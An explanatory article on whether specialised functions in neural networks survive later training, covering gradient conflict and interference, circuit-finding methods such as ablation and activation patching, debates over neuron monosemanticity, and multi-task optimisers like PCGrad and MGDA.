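# Do specialised functions in a neural network survive training on other objectives?

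## What does it mean for one objective to interfere with a specialised function?

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). A training program sets the weights by measuring how badly the network does on a batch of examples, changing each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the network do better, and repeating this many thousands of times.

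During training, parts of a neural network often develop specialised functions, such as recognising a harmful request or tracking which object is in which box. Developers usually then train the same weights to write code, follow instructions or please human raters, using examples that may be unrelated to the earlier function. That function does not always survive the further training.

### Weights, loss and gradient

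A network's loss is a number that measures how badly it does, so it falls as the outputs improve. A language model's loss on a text is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next. An objective is a loss that training tries to lower or a reward it tries to raise. Rewards are used in reinforcement learning (RL), where the model produces its own outputs and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. A reward is in effect a loss with the opposite sign, so the same arithmetic applies to both.

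The gradient of a loss has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Together, the entries give the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the learning rate, or step size, scales how far they move.

Objectives interfere with each other through the parameters they share. *Recon* (Shi, Li et al., 2023), a study of networks that learn several tasks at once, divides the weights into task-specific parameters, which serve one task, and shared parameters, which serve them all. A training step for one task changes the shared parameters for every task. A standard language model has almost no task-specific parameters, so the weights that help it write a sonnet also help it check a proof.

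### A function and the parts that carry it out

A specialised function is a scorable task that a model performs on a definable set of inputs. One example is making a verb agree with its subject. English requires "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The nearest noun is "cabinet" in both sentences, so a model that relies on the nearest noun gets one of them wrong. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, scored open language models on such pairs, counting a pair as correct only when the model preferred the right verb in both sentences. Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, got 99% of the pairs right within the first 2% of its training.

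To make a verb agree with its subject, the network has to register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the verb's position, and favour the matching verb form there. A component is any part of the network that researchers can alter separately: a neuron, one small unit of computation; an attention head, which carries information from earlier words to later ones; an expert, a block of weights that only some inputs use; or any chosen set of weights. A set of components that together carry out a function is a circuit. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head captured the main channel for subject-verb agreement.

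New training can change the loss on the cabinet sentences, the answers, or the circuit, and these need not change together. At the end of training, Pythia-1b typically gave the right verb about thirty times the probability of the wrong one. Further training on Python code, for example, could reduce that ratio to three to one without changing any answers, and most people would still call that damage.

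### Training together or in turn

Joint training means training on several objectives at the same time. *CRLoMTL* (Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, in which the total loss is a weighted sum of the separate losses, and its gradient is the same weighted sum of the separate gradients. Sequential training means training on one objective after another.

Under joint training, an update that damages a specialised function raises the corresponding loss, so the next step includes a correction. Sequential training no longer computes the gradient for the old objective, so damage can accumulate. Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in an earlier ability during later training. Joint training can also cause negative transfer, which means worse results on a task than training on that task alone would have given.

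Developers differ on whether to mix domains during RL or train on them one after another. The Chinese company MiniMax mixes reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks in every stage of its RL because, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), when domains follow one another, gains in the latest erode the earlier ones. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, which describes a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose mostly sequential RL, arguing that its stages rarely degrade what the model learned before. They still had to choose the order carefully, and they added a repair stage because scores drifted during training. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain, first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and then by RL. It then trained a single model to match all the specialists. These developers describe recipes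 that worked on different models with different data, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to.

### What a small update does to another loss

Let loss A be the loss on the inputs that require the function, here the cabinet sentences, and let g_A be its gradient at the starting weights. Let d be a small update to those weights, made for any reason, which lists how far each one moves.

For each weight, the change in loss is roughly the slope times the distance moved. Adding this up over all the weights gives the inner product g_A·d. That would be the whole answer if the slopes stayed as they were, but they change as the weights move, and a square table of numbers, the Hessian H, records how fast. After a fraction t of the move the gradient is about g_A + tHd. Its average over the whole move is g_A + ½Hd, and the inner product of that average with d is the change in the loss:

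change in loss A ≈ g_A·d + ½ d′Hd

(The mark on d′ means only that d stands as a row, so that d′Hd comes out as one number.)

The first-order term, g_A·d, is positive if the update moves uphill on loss A and negative if it moves downhill. The curvature term, ½ d′Hd, accounts for how the slope changes along the update. At a minimum of loss A, the slope is zero in every direction, and any update that changes the loss to second order raises it.

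Because d is the actual displacement, the formula holds for any training method. This includes the many optimisers that rescale the gradient before each step, so that d no longer points directly down any objective's gradient.

### When gradients conflict

Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss gradients for objectives A and B are g_A = (1, 1) and g_B = (1, −2). Lowering the first weight helps both objectives, but lowering the second helps A and hurts B.

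The usual way to compare two gradients is their cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Here the inner product is 1 − 2 = −1 and the lengths are √2 and √5, so the cosine is −0.32. A negative value is called a gradient conflict. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a widely used method that, when two gradients conflict, removes the component of each that opposes the other before the step.

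If we now train on B alone with step size 0.1, the update is (−0.1, 0.2), and loss A rises by −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. Harm to one function from weight updates computed for another objective is called gradient interference.

Joint training on the same two objectives, by contrast, lowers both losses. The summed gradient is (2, −1), so the update is (−0.2, 0.1). Loss A falls by 0.1, half of the 0.2 it would have fallen with training on A alone. The conflict reduces B's progress by only a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4.

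The harm to a task also depends on the sizes of the gradients, which the cosine leaves out. *ACE-Brain-0* (Gong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model for robots, cars and drones, splits the effect of one joint step on a task into the task's own contribution, the cross terms from the other tasks and a curvature term. It notes that persistently negative cross terms may slow a task's progress, stall it or raise its loss. All three can happen at the same angle between gradients. If B's gradient were twice as long, (2, −4), the joint step would leave loss A unchanged, and if it were three times as long, loss A would rise by 0.1, although the cosine is −0.32 at every length.

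Some researchers therefore compare each task's gradient with the combined gradient, which training follows. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) identifies conflict with the combined gradient as the danger. *PiKE* (2025), whose experiments found conflicts to be rare in the training of large language models, also defines conflict this way. In the original example, A conflicts with B, but A's inner product with the summed gradient is +1, so there is no conflict under the second definition. There is a conflict under both definitions only with the tripled gradient.

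Conflict is a relation between two gradients at one setting of the weights, whereas interference is damage to a function. Either can occur without the other. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026), suppressing the conflict barely changed the trade-off, and in *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw substantial damage from gradients that agreed.

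Harm between real objectives can be lopsided, which the first-order term cannot explain. With equal step sizes that term is symmetric, so a step on A alone raises loss B by the same 0.1. Yang and colleagues found that RL on instruction following could hurt a model's standing with human raters, while later RL on human preferences had a negligible effect on instruction following, so they trained instruction following first. They mention some harm in the other direction elsewhere, so the asymmetry is not clear-cut. Part of it could come from stages of different lengths, from scores that are not losses, or from curvature, since each objective has its own Hessian.

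### When there is no gradient to conflict with

Let loss A be ½(100x² + y²), where x and y are the two weights, and suppose that training on A has reached the minimum at (0, 0). The gradient of A is zero there, so its inner product with any other gradient is also zero and the two gradients cannot conflict.

Training on B now moves the weights to (0.1, 0.5). Loss A rises to ½(100 × 0.01 + 0.25) = 0.625. The weights moved a fifth as far in x as in y, but the movement in x accounts for 0.5 of the rise, or 80%, because the loss curves a hundred times more sharply in that direction. A move of the same total length would have raised loss A by 0.13 if it were entirely along y and by 13 if it were entirely along x.

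*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. After long pretraining, the gradient of the pretraining loss is small, so the curvature term dominates. Forgetting is then about half the squared distance the weights move times the curvature in that direction. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) had made the same argument for networks that learn tasks in sequence. The approximation is local, and Watts and colleagues warn that low curvature does not guarantee little forgetting when the weights move so far that a quadratic no longer fits the loss.

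For a specialised function, a small gradient on the pretraining loss can mislead, because it is an average over all kinds of text. The gradient on the cabinet sentences alone may be sizeable but cancelled by opposing gradients from other text, which keeps the weights in place. If so, removing the other text brings back the first-order term.

Smaller steps do not help if they lead to the same place. In the example, fifty tiny steps from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.5) leave loss A at 0.625, just as one large step does. Including the gradient of A in the updates can help, because it counters changes that raise loss A. At (0.1, 0.5) this gradient is (10, 0.5), which is steep, and the next update would include it under joint training but not under sequential training.

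### Four fates of a function

Suppose we test the model on the cabinet sentences again after training on B. The function may be kept, with the same components doing the same job. It may have moved to other components. It may be masked, meaning that it no longer shows in behaviour, but the mechanism is still present and a small intervention can restore it. Or it may be erased, in which case the model would have to learn it again.

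Researchers have reported all of these outcomes. The survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes fine-tuned models whose circuit components kept their roles. A function can also move when the objective never changes. In Pythia-1b, two attention heads controlled agreement early in training and a different head controlled it later, while the scores barely changed. Masking and erasure both occurred in a single run in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model only on new facts. The model's recall of old facts collapsed, partly returned and then slowly decayed.

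A benchmark score is not enough to distinguish these cases. The score would be good whether the function stayed in place or moved, so a developer who monitors the original attention head would not learn from the score that the function had moved. A bad score could mean that the function was either masked or erased. If the developer meant to remove a harmful function, the low score would look like success in either case, although a masked function could return after a little more training.

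## How can we tell that a component performs a function?

To show that a component performs a function, researchers have to change the component and see what happens to the function. For example, Yao and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. They could not have done this just by observing which neurons respond to plural subjects, because a neuron may respond to plurals without any later part of the network using its output.

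A component is necessary for a function if the function fails without it, and sufficient if it alone restores the function. A component can be one without the other. For example, if two attention heads each carry the subject's number to the verb, each head is sufficient but neither is necessary.

### Switching a component off

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a function. The researcher scores the model on inputs that require the function, replaces the component's output with something uninformative, and scores the model again on the same inputs.

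Researchers can replace a component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its output on some other input. Zero is the harshest choice because later layers may never receive it in normal operation, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that copy a word from earlier in the text. In their larger models, the circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy when every connection outside them carried a signal from another input, but accuracy fell to near chance when those connections carried zero.

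Removing any large set of components harms a network somewhat, so the drop in accuracy from removing a circuit should be compared with the drop from removing other components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a random set of the same size and mix of component types. It defines necessity as the accuracy after removing the random set, minus the accuracy after removing the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% right when intact, 75% without the random set and 30% without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points, but about 15 of those would be expected from removing a comparable random set.

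Ablation can also miss a component that performs the function, as with the two heads above. Makou and colleagues describe earlier work in which backup heads contributed more after researchers removed an important head.

### Swapping a signal between two runs

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run of the model with its output from another run. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and then on "The key to the cabinet", saving every component's output both times. The researcher then reruns the model on one of the phrases, but replaces one component's output with the output saved from the other phrase and lets the rest of the network compute as usual.

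Putting the singular signal into the plural sentence tests necessity. If the model moves from "are" towards "is", it needed that component's signal to get the plural right. Putting the plural signal into the singular sentence tests sufficiency. If the model moves from "is" to "are", that signal was enough to produce the plural answer when the rest of the network was running, including whatever turns "plural" into "are".

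The two sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Patching a component that detects that a verb comes next would therefore have no effect, although ablating it might make both answers wrong. This makes patching a more specific test than ablation. The saved signal can also come from another model, such as the same network before later training.

Running the model separately for every component takes a lot of compute when the components are neurons. Li and Subramani studied models with more than 200,000 neurons each, so they used a shortcut called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It multiplies the difference between a component's two signals by the gradient of the model's score with respect to the component's signal. This is the same slope-times-distance estimate as for a small weight update, except that EAP-IG averages the slope over points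 between the two signals to allow for curvature. Another shortcut, relevance patching (RelP), replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the network.

### Learning which weights to keep

Both methods need a list of candidate components. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead used training to select among individual weights. Earlier work had grouped neurons by their connections or activity but did not identify what function each group performed.

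They froze a trained network and gave each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. At each step they drew a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities and multiplied the weights by it. They then adjusted the probabilities to lower the loss on one chosen task, with a penalty for keeping weights. At the end they kept every weight whose probability was above one half. The mask could keep or remove a weight but not rescale it, which limited the procedure's ability to build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

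The weights that remain are sufficient for the task. Inverting the mask, so that it removes exactly those weights, tests whether they are necessary.

In one experiment, networks had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, from separate inputs. They in effect learned addition twice, although a single adder could have served for both sums. In a simple feedforward network, the mask for the first sum gave 100% accuracy on that sum and 1%, which is chance, on the second. Inverting the mask gave 20% on the first and 94% on the second. The separation was cleaner in a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps and where the inverted mask gave 2% and 100%.

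Csordás and colleagues concluded that common networks specialise but often fail to reuse a submodule when the same operation is needed again. When addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the networks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Sharing seemed to depend more on the location of the inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the operations. If a network has two separate adders, training might damage one and leave the other intact. However, Csordás and colleagues cautioned that even the separation between addition and multiplication might be too weak to prevent forgetting. They studied small networks on artificial tasks, so the finding may not apply to language models.

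### Faithfulness and overlap

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Suppose the full model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, while the circuit alone gives 0.8 and 0.2. By accuracy, the match is perfect. Makou and colleagues also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each of the full model's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the circuit's probability, and adds these up:

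0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04

Zero would be a perfect match. A circuit that gave "are" only 0.4 would score about 0.55.

A loose definition of a circuit can make the circuit seem to perform better than it does. If the test keeps every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only the chosen connections, it also lets through much of the signal from the rest of the network. Makou and colleagues found that keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

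Researchers often compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have ten components each and share six, their overlap is 6/14, or about 0.43.

The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the circuits. In a network of 100 components, two random sets of ten share about one component, an overlap of 1/19, or 0.05. Two random sets of fifty share about 25, an overlap of 25/75, or 0.33. An overlap of 0.3 would therefore be far above chance for two circuits of ten components, but not for two circuits of fifty.

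### Whole components and neurons give different answers

Li and Subramani asked whether a circuit stays the same across examples of one task and differs from the circuits of other tasks. They studied five language models with about two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they defined a circuit as the 10% of components with the largest estimated effects. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

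They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the part of each layer that contains the neurons), and once with single neurons. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's.

| Li and Subramani's results | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
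|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Whole components are stable across examples but hardly specific to a task. With circuits found by EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Addition was an exception. Ablating the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

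Neurons show the opposite pattern. Few recur from example to example, but ablating those that do usually harms performance on their own task far more than on others. In one test, however, where the model had to work out which of two people receives something, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

The components identified also depend on the method. EAP-IG and RelP produced whole-component circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who used one method before training and the other afterwards could therefore report a large change in a model that had not changed.

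### Why a negative result needs a positive control

Searches can find different circuits for the same computation. Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models the same copying task with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common. In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an overlap of 0.366, close to the 0.385 found when the search was repeated within a single band using fresh examples. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of specialisation. Circuits from one search also worked about as well on the test examples from another. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own.

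Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words. But a method that wasn't sensitive enough to detect separate mechanisms would have given the same result. To rule this out, they needed a positive control, in which the method is tested on a case where separate mechanisms are known to exist.

They trained ten small four-layer transformers (the network design behind most language models) on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model which rule to follow. Under one rule, it had to find an earlier occurrence of the queried symbol in the prompt and copy the symbol after it. Under the other, it had to look up the queried symbol in a table memorised during training and ignore the rest of the prompt. Seven of the ten models learned both rules.

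Before searching for circuits, Makou and colleagues checked by direct ablation that the rules used different parts of each model. A model passed if removing the attention heads from three of its layers broke copying but left the memorised answers intact, and removing the MLP blocks from those layers did the reverse. Six models passed.

In those six, the circuits for the two rules had an average overlap of 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789. Connections found for only one rule did not help with the other. The method could therefore find separate mechanisms, which makes the negative result for word frequency much more credible.

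The control was an easy case, however, because one rule relied on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. The method might still miss two mechanisms that use different neurons in the same block, and Makou and colleagues did not test for specialisation inside components. For word frequency, they could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

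Positive findings need a control too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. If a procedure finds an equally convincing agreement circuit in an untrained network, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence. The control is especially important for learned masks, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training.

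### Do most neurons have one job?

For years, most interpretability researchers thought that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. They usually explained this by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. In autumn 2026, several researchers challenged this view.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that they depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one function.

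*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels and when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. This neuron has two functions if we judge by its inputs but one if we judge by its output, so part of the disagreement is about how to define a function.

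Ablation gives some evidence that few neurons matter at a time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts of another Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single or dominant role, though some combine unrelated roles.

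That ablation result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token, a word or piece of a word, when loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore be harder to explain even if its neurons are just as clean, because each prediction depends on more of them.

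*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to keep part of the older view. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared channel called the residual stream. Linsefors expects the compression to happen in that channel rather than in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

None of this contradicts Li and Subramani's finding that the neurons behind a task vary between examples. A neuron that fires for the Titanic may have one clear function and still help with only one science question in a thousand. A function can also require many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. To that extent, the case for neurons with one clear function looks fairly strong,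 but the 90% figure depends too much on definitions to measure how separate a network's functions are.

### How the unit changes a claim of damage

Suppose that training on code destroys five of the 18 agreement neurons in Pythia-1b, but the MLP blocks containing them still contribute to agreement. The list of blocks involved would be the same before and after training, an overlap of 1, while the lists of neurons would have an overlap of 13/18, or 0.72. If the remaining 13 neurons were enough for agreement, the model's answers might not change.

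Analysing whole components can miss damage to a function or attribute the damage to the wrong one. Li and Subramani's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 under EAP-IG, so the same overlap between a function's circuits before and after training would be weak evidence that the function had survived. Most tasks also use the same MLP blocks, so damage to a block rarely affects only one function.

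A search for the neurons that perform a function can wrongly suggest that training damaged it, because different examples can identify different neurons even when the weights haven't changed. A fair comparison uses the same examples before and after training, and repeats the search on the unchanged model to measure how much the list of neurons varies anyway. Another option is to track each neuron individually. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. Where that holds, it is reasonable to track individual neurons, although a neuron's old function may now serve a new behaviour.

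Attention heads may also be the wrong unit to test. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple subcomponents, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Their training procedure also requires the model's output to stay about the same when an adversary chooses which unneeded subcomponents to remove. In a language model with 67 million parameters, the subcomponents in attention layers typically spanned several heads. Damage to one such subcomponent could weaken several heads slightly, and a researcher who ablated the heads one at a time might find none of them necessary.

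Subcomponents have the advantage of being made of weights, which are what training changes. But the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is far smaller than the models Li and Subramani studied. Further training also changes the weight matrices, so a researcher would have to either decompose the new model separately or keep the old subcomponents and measure how much of the new weights they still explain. If two separate decompositions disagreed, the researcher would need to know how much decompositions of the same model disagree.

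## Do conflicting gradients predict which tasks suffer in joint training?

Experiments suggest that conflicting gradients predict fairly well how smoothly a task trains alongside others, but predict poorly which tasks end up worse. Researchers had earlier built a family of optimisers on the idea that these conflicts cause negative transfer. That explanation seems natural, and a training program can measure the conflicts at every step, without waiting for tests of the finished model.

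### Methods that remove conflict

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) treated the task losses as separate quantities instead of adding them up. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other setting of its weights lowers one task's loss without raising another's. To look for such networks, the paper adapted the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which considers every weighted average of the task gradients and steps against the shortest one. To first order, that step lowers all the losses, unless the shortest average is zero, in which case no direction lowers them all.

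Two years later, *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* proposed that joint training goes wrong when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the summed loss curves sharply upwards along the update. The longer gradient then dominates the sum. Because of the curvature, the dominant task improves less than its slope alone would indicate, and the other task worsens more. On this view, conflict alone would do no harm, since a step against the summed gradient still lowers the total loss.

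The proposed remedy, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), attacks the first condition. One training step works like this:

1. Compute each task's gradient separately.
2. Compare each task's gradient with the other tasks' original gradients, in random order. Wherever the inner product is negative, subtract the part that opposes the other gradient. For tasks A and B, this replaces g_A with g_A − (g_A·g_B / |g_B|²) g_B.
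3. Add up the altered gradients and step against the sum.

In the earlier example, g_A = (1, 1) and g_B = (1, −2), so their inner product is −1 and their squared lengths are 2 and 5. Projection turns g_A into (1, 1) + ⅕(1, −2) = (1.2, 0.6), and g_B into (1, −2) + ½(1, 1) = (1.5, −1.5). The projected gradients sum to (2.7, −0.9), whereas the original gradients sum to (2, −1).

The PCGrad update is longer than the plain one, so a fair comparison uses the same step length for both. The table shows the first-order decrease in each loss per unit of step length.

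| Update | Equivalent task weights, A to B | Fall in loss A | Fall in loss B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (2, −1) | 1 to 1 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| PCGrad, (2.7, −0.9) | 1.25 to 1 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| MGDA, (1, 0) | 2 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

PCGrad speeds up A by about 41% and slows B by about 12%, and MGDA favours A over B even more strongly. Both methods move in a direction that a weighted sum of the two gradients could have given. PCGrad's direction, (2.7, −0.9), is 1.5 g_A + 1.2 g_B. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) proved in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad always amounts to changing the weights on the task losses, although the weights vary from step to step and, with more than two tasks, are partly random. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad increases the weight on the shorter one more.

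*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* also proved that PCGrad reaches a lower total loss after one step than the plain sum of the gradients if the curvature and step size are large enough and the cosine is at or below −2|g_A||g_B| / (|g_A|² + |g_B|²). In the example, the cosine is −0.32, so one gradient would have to be at least about six times as long as the other to meet the last condition, and the ratio is only 1.6. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad could still do better in the example, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. In experiments, PCGrad raised results on multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30 percentage points.

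### Does a weighted sum do as well?

Kurin and colleagues suspected that the plain sum had been at a disadvantage in earlier comparisons. They gave it the standard protections against overfitting: a penalty on large weights, dropout (switching off random units during training) and early stopping, which keeps the version that does best on held-out data. They compared it with PCGrad, MGDA and several other special optimisers on overlapping digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. None of the special optimisers consistently beat the plain sum.

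The robot result contradicts the large gain reported for PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues eliminated that advantage with ordinary stabilising measures, such as a larger store of past experience and better reward normalisation. The special optimisers were also slower, because most of them need a separate gradient for every task. On the face attributes, PCGrad took roughly 35 times as long as the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

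Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special optimisers seemed to help because they act as regularisers, which reduce overfitting. With two tasks, for instance, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the gradients are (1, 1) and (−3, −3), projection reduces both to zero, even though a step against their sum would still lower the total loss. On the face attributes without other regularisation, the special optimisers delayed overfitting much as a weight penalty did, and the plain sum matched them when its training was stopped earlier.

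They also tested an optimiser called GradDrop, which randomly discards entries of the task gradients to reduce sign disagreements. Discarding entries without looking at their signs takes less computation and worked about as well. This is some evidence against the conflict hypothesis, because if conflicting gradients caused the harm, taking signs into account should have worked better.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) made a different objection, which is that comparing an optimiser only with equal task weights can make a shift in the trade-off between tasks look like progress. Suppose a developer trains many networks, each with different fixed weights on tasks A and B, and plots the final loss on A against the final loss on B. The points trace a curve of available trade-offs. If an optimiser lands on this curve,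 some pair of fixed weights would have given the same result. It has to land below the curve, with a lower loss on one task and no higher loss on the other, to show that it reduces interference.

A network that minimises a weighted sum of the losses, with positive weights, is Pareto-optimal, because any network that lowered one loss without raising the other would have a smaller sum. But a Pareto-optimal network does not always minimise such a sum. For example, if only three networks were possible, with losses on A and B of (0, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 0), the middle one would be Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum would select it. Equal weights give averages of 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and unequal weights make one of the outer averages even lower. This cannot happen with convex losses, because averaging the parameters of the first and third networks would give a network with a loss of at most 1.5 on each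 task, which is better than the middle one. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so a special optimiser might in principle reach good trade-offs that fixed weights miss.

Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and one other language, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. Sampling a task more often has the same effect, on average, as giving its loss more weight. With Chinese or German as the other language, MGDA, PCGrad and three other optimisers gave the same trade-offs between the two languages as training with fixed shares. In most runs, the task weights these optimisers set barely changed during training.

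The result for Romanian, which had about 610,000 training examples against 41 million for French, was more surprising. There was no trade-off on test sentences, because a sampling split of roughly 30 to 70 was best for both languages. The special optimisers stayed close to equal weights and did clearly worse.

Tuning can also make a method look better than it is. Xin and colleagues simulated searches over three learning rates and found that shifting the three values slightly made the best result vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. A new optimiser's advantage can therefore hold across several seeds and still come from a lucky choice of learning rates.

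### Harder problems and unequal tasks

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, replied that the critics had used problems that were too easy to balance. They proved that several specialised optimisers reduce to equal weights when two tasks have gradients of equal length. Tests on pairs of similar tasks could therefore have shown little or no advantage over equal weights. Their reply addresses comparisons with equal weights better than it addresses the Pareto-curve argument, which concerns every choice of weights.

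They first compared 16 methods, including the plain sum, on images of two overlapping digits. The network had to name one digit and redraw the other, so the tasks had different losses and gradients of different lengths. Eight special optimisers, not including PCGrad or MGDA, did well enough to be tested on harder problems. They searched over learning rates for each method, and over regularisation on most problems, then trained the best configuration at least twice more.

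Next they made a street-scene problem, Cityscapes, harder in steps. The network started with two tasks, assigning each pixel to one of seven classes and estimating disparity, which indicates distance. They then shrank the network, added the task of separating individual objects, raised the image resolution, and increased the number of classes to 19. At each step they compared training on the plain sum of the task losses with IMTL, an optimiser whose update has the same cosine with every task's gradient. Shrinking the network made little difference. IMTL began to help when they added the third task, and its advantage grew substantially with the 19 classes.

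The score below is the average change relative to networks trained on each task alone, so negative numbers mean negative transfer. QM9 is a dataset of small molecules, and the network predicted 11 of their properties.

| Gama and Grassi's results | Plain sum | Fixed weights | Best special optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Cityscapes, three tasks, 19 classes | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
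| QM9 | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Both the special optimisers and fixed weights clearly beat the plain sum. Gama and Grassi obtained the fixed weights by running a special optimiser, smoothing the task weights it had chosen up to the end of training, and retraining with those weights held constant. Searching all combinations of 11 weights would be impractical, so a special optimiser may be worth using just to find reasonable weights in one run. Fixed weights were also less reliable on QM9, where one set gave results from about −50% to −95%.

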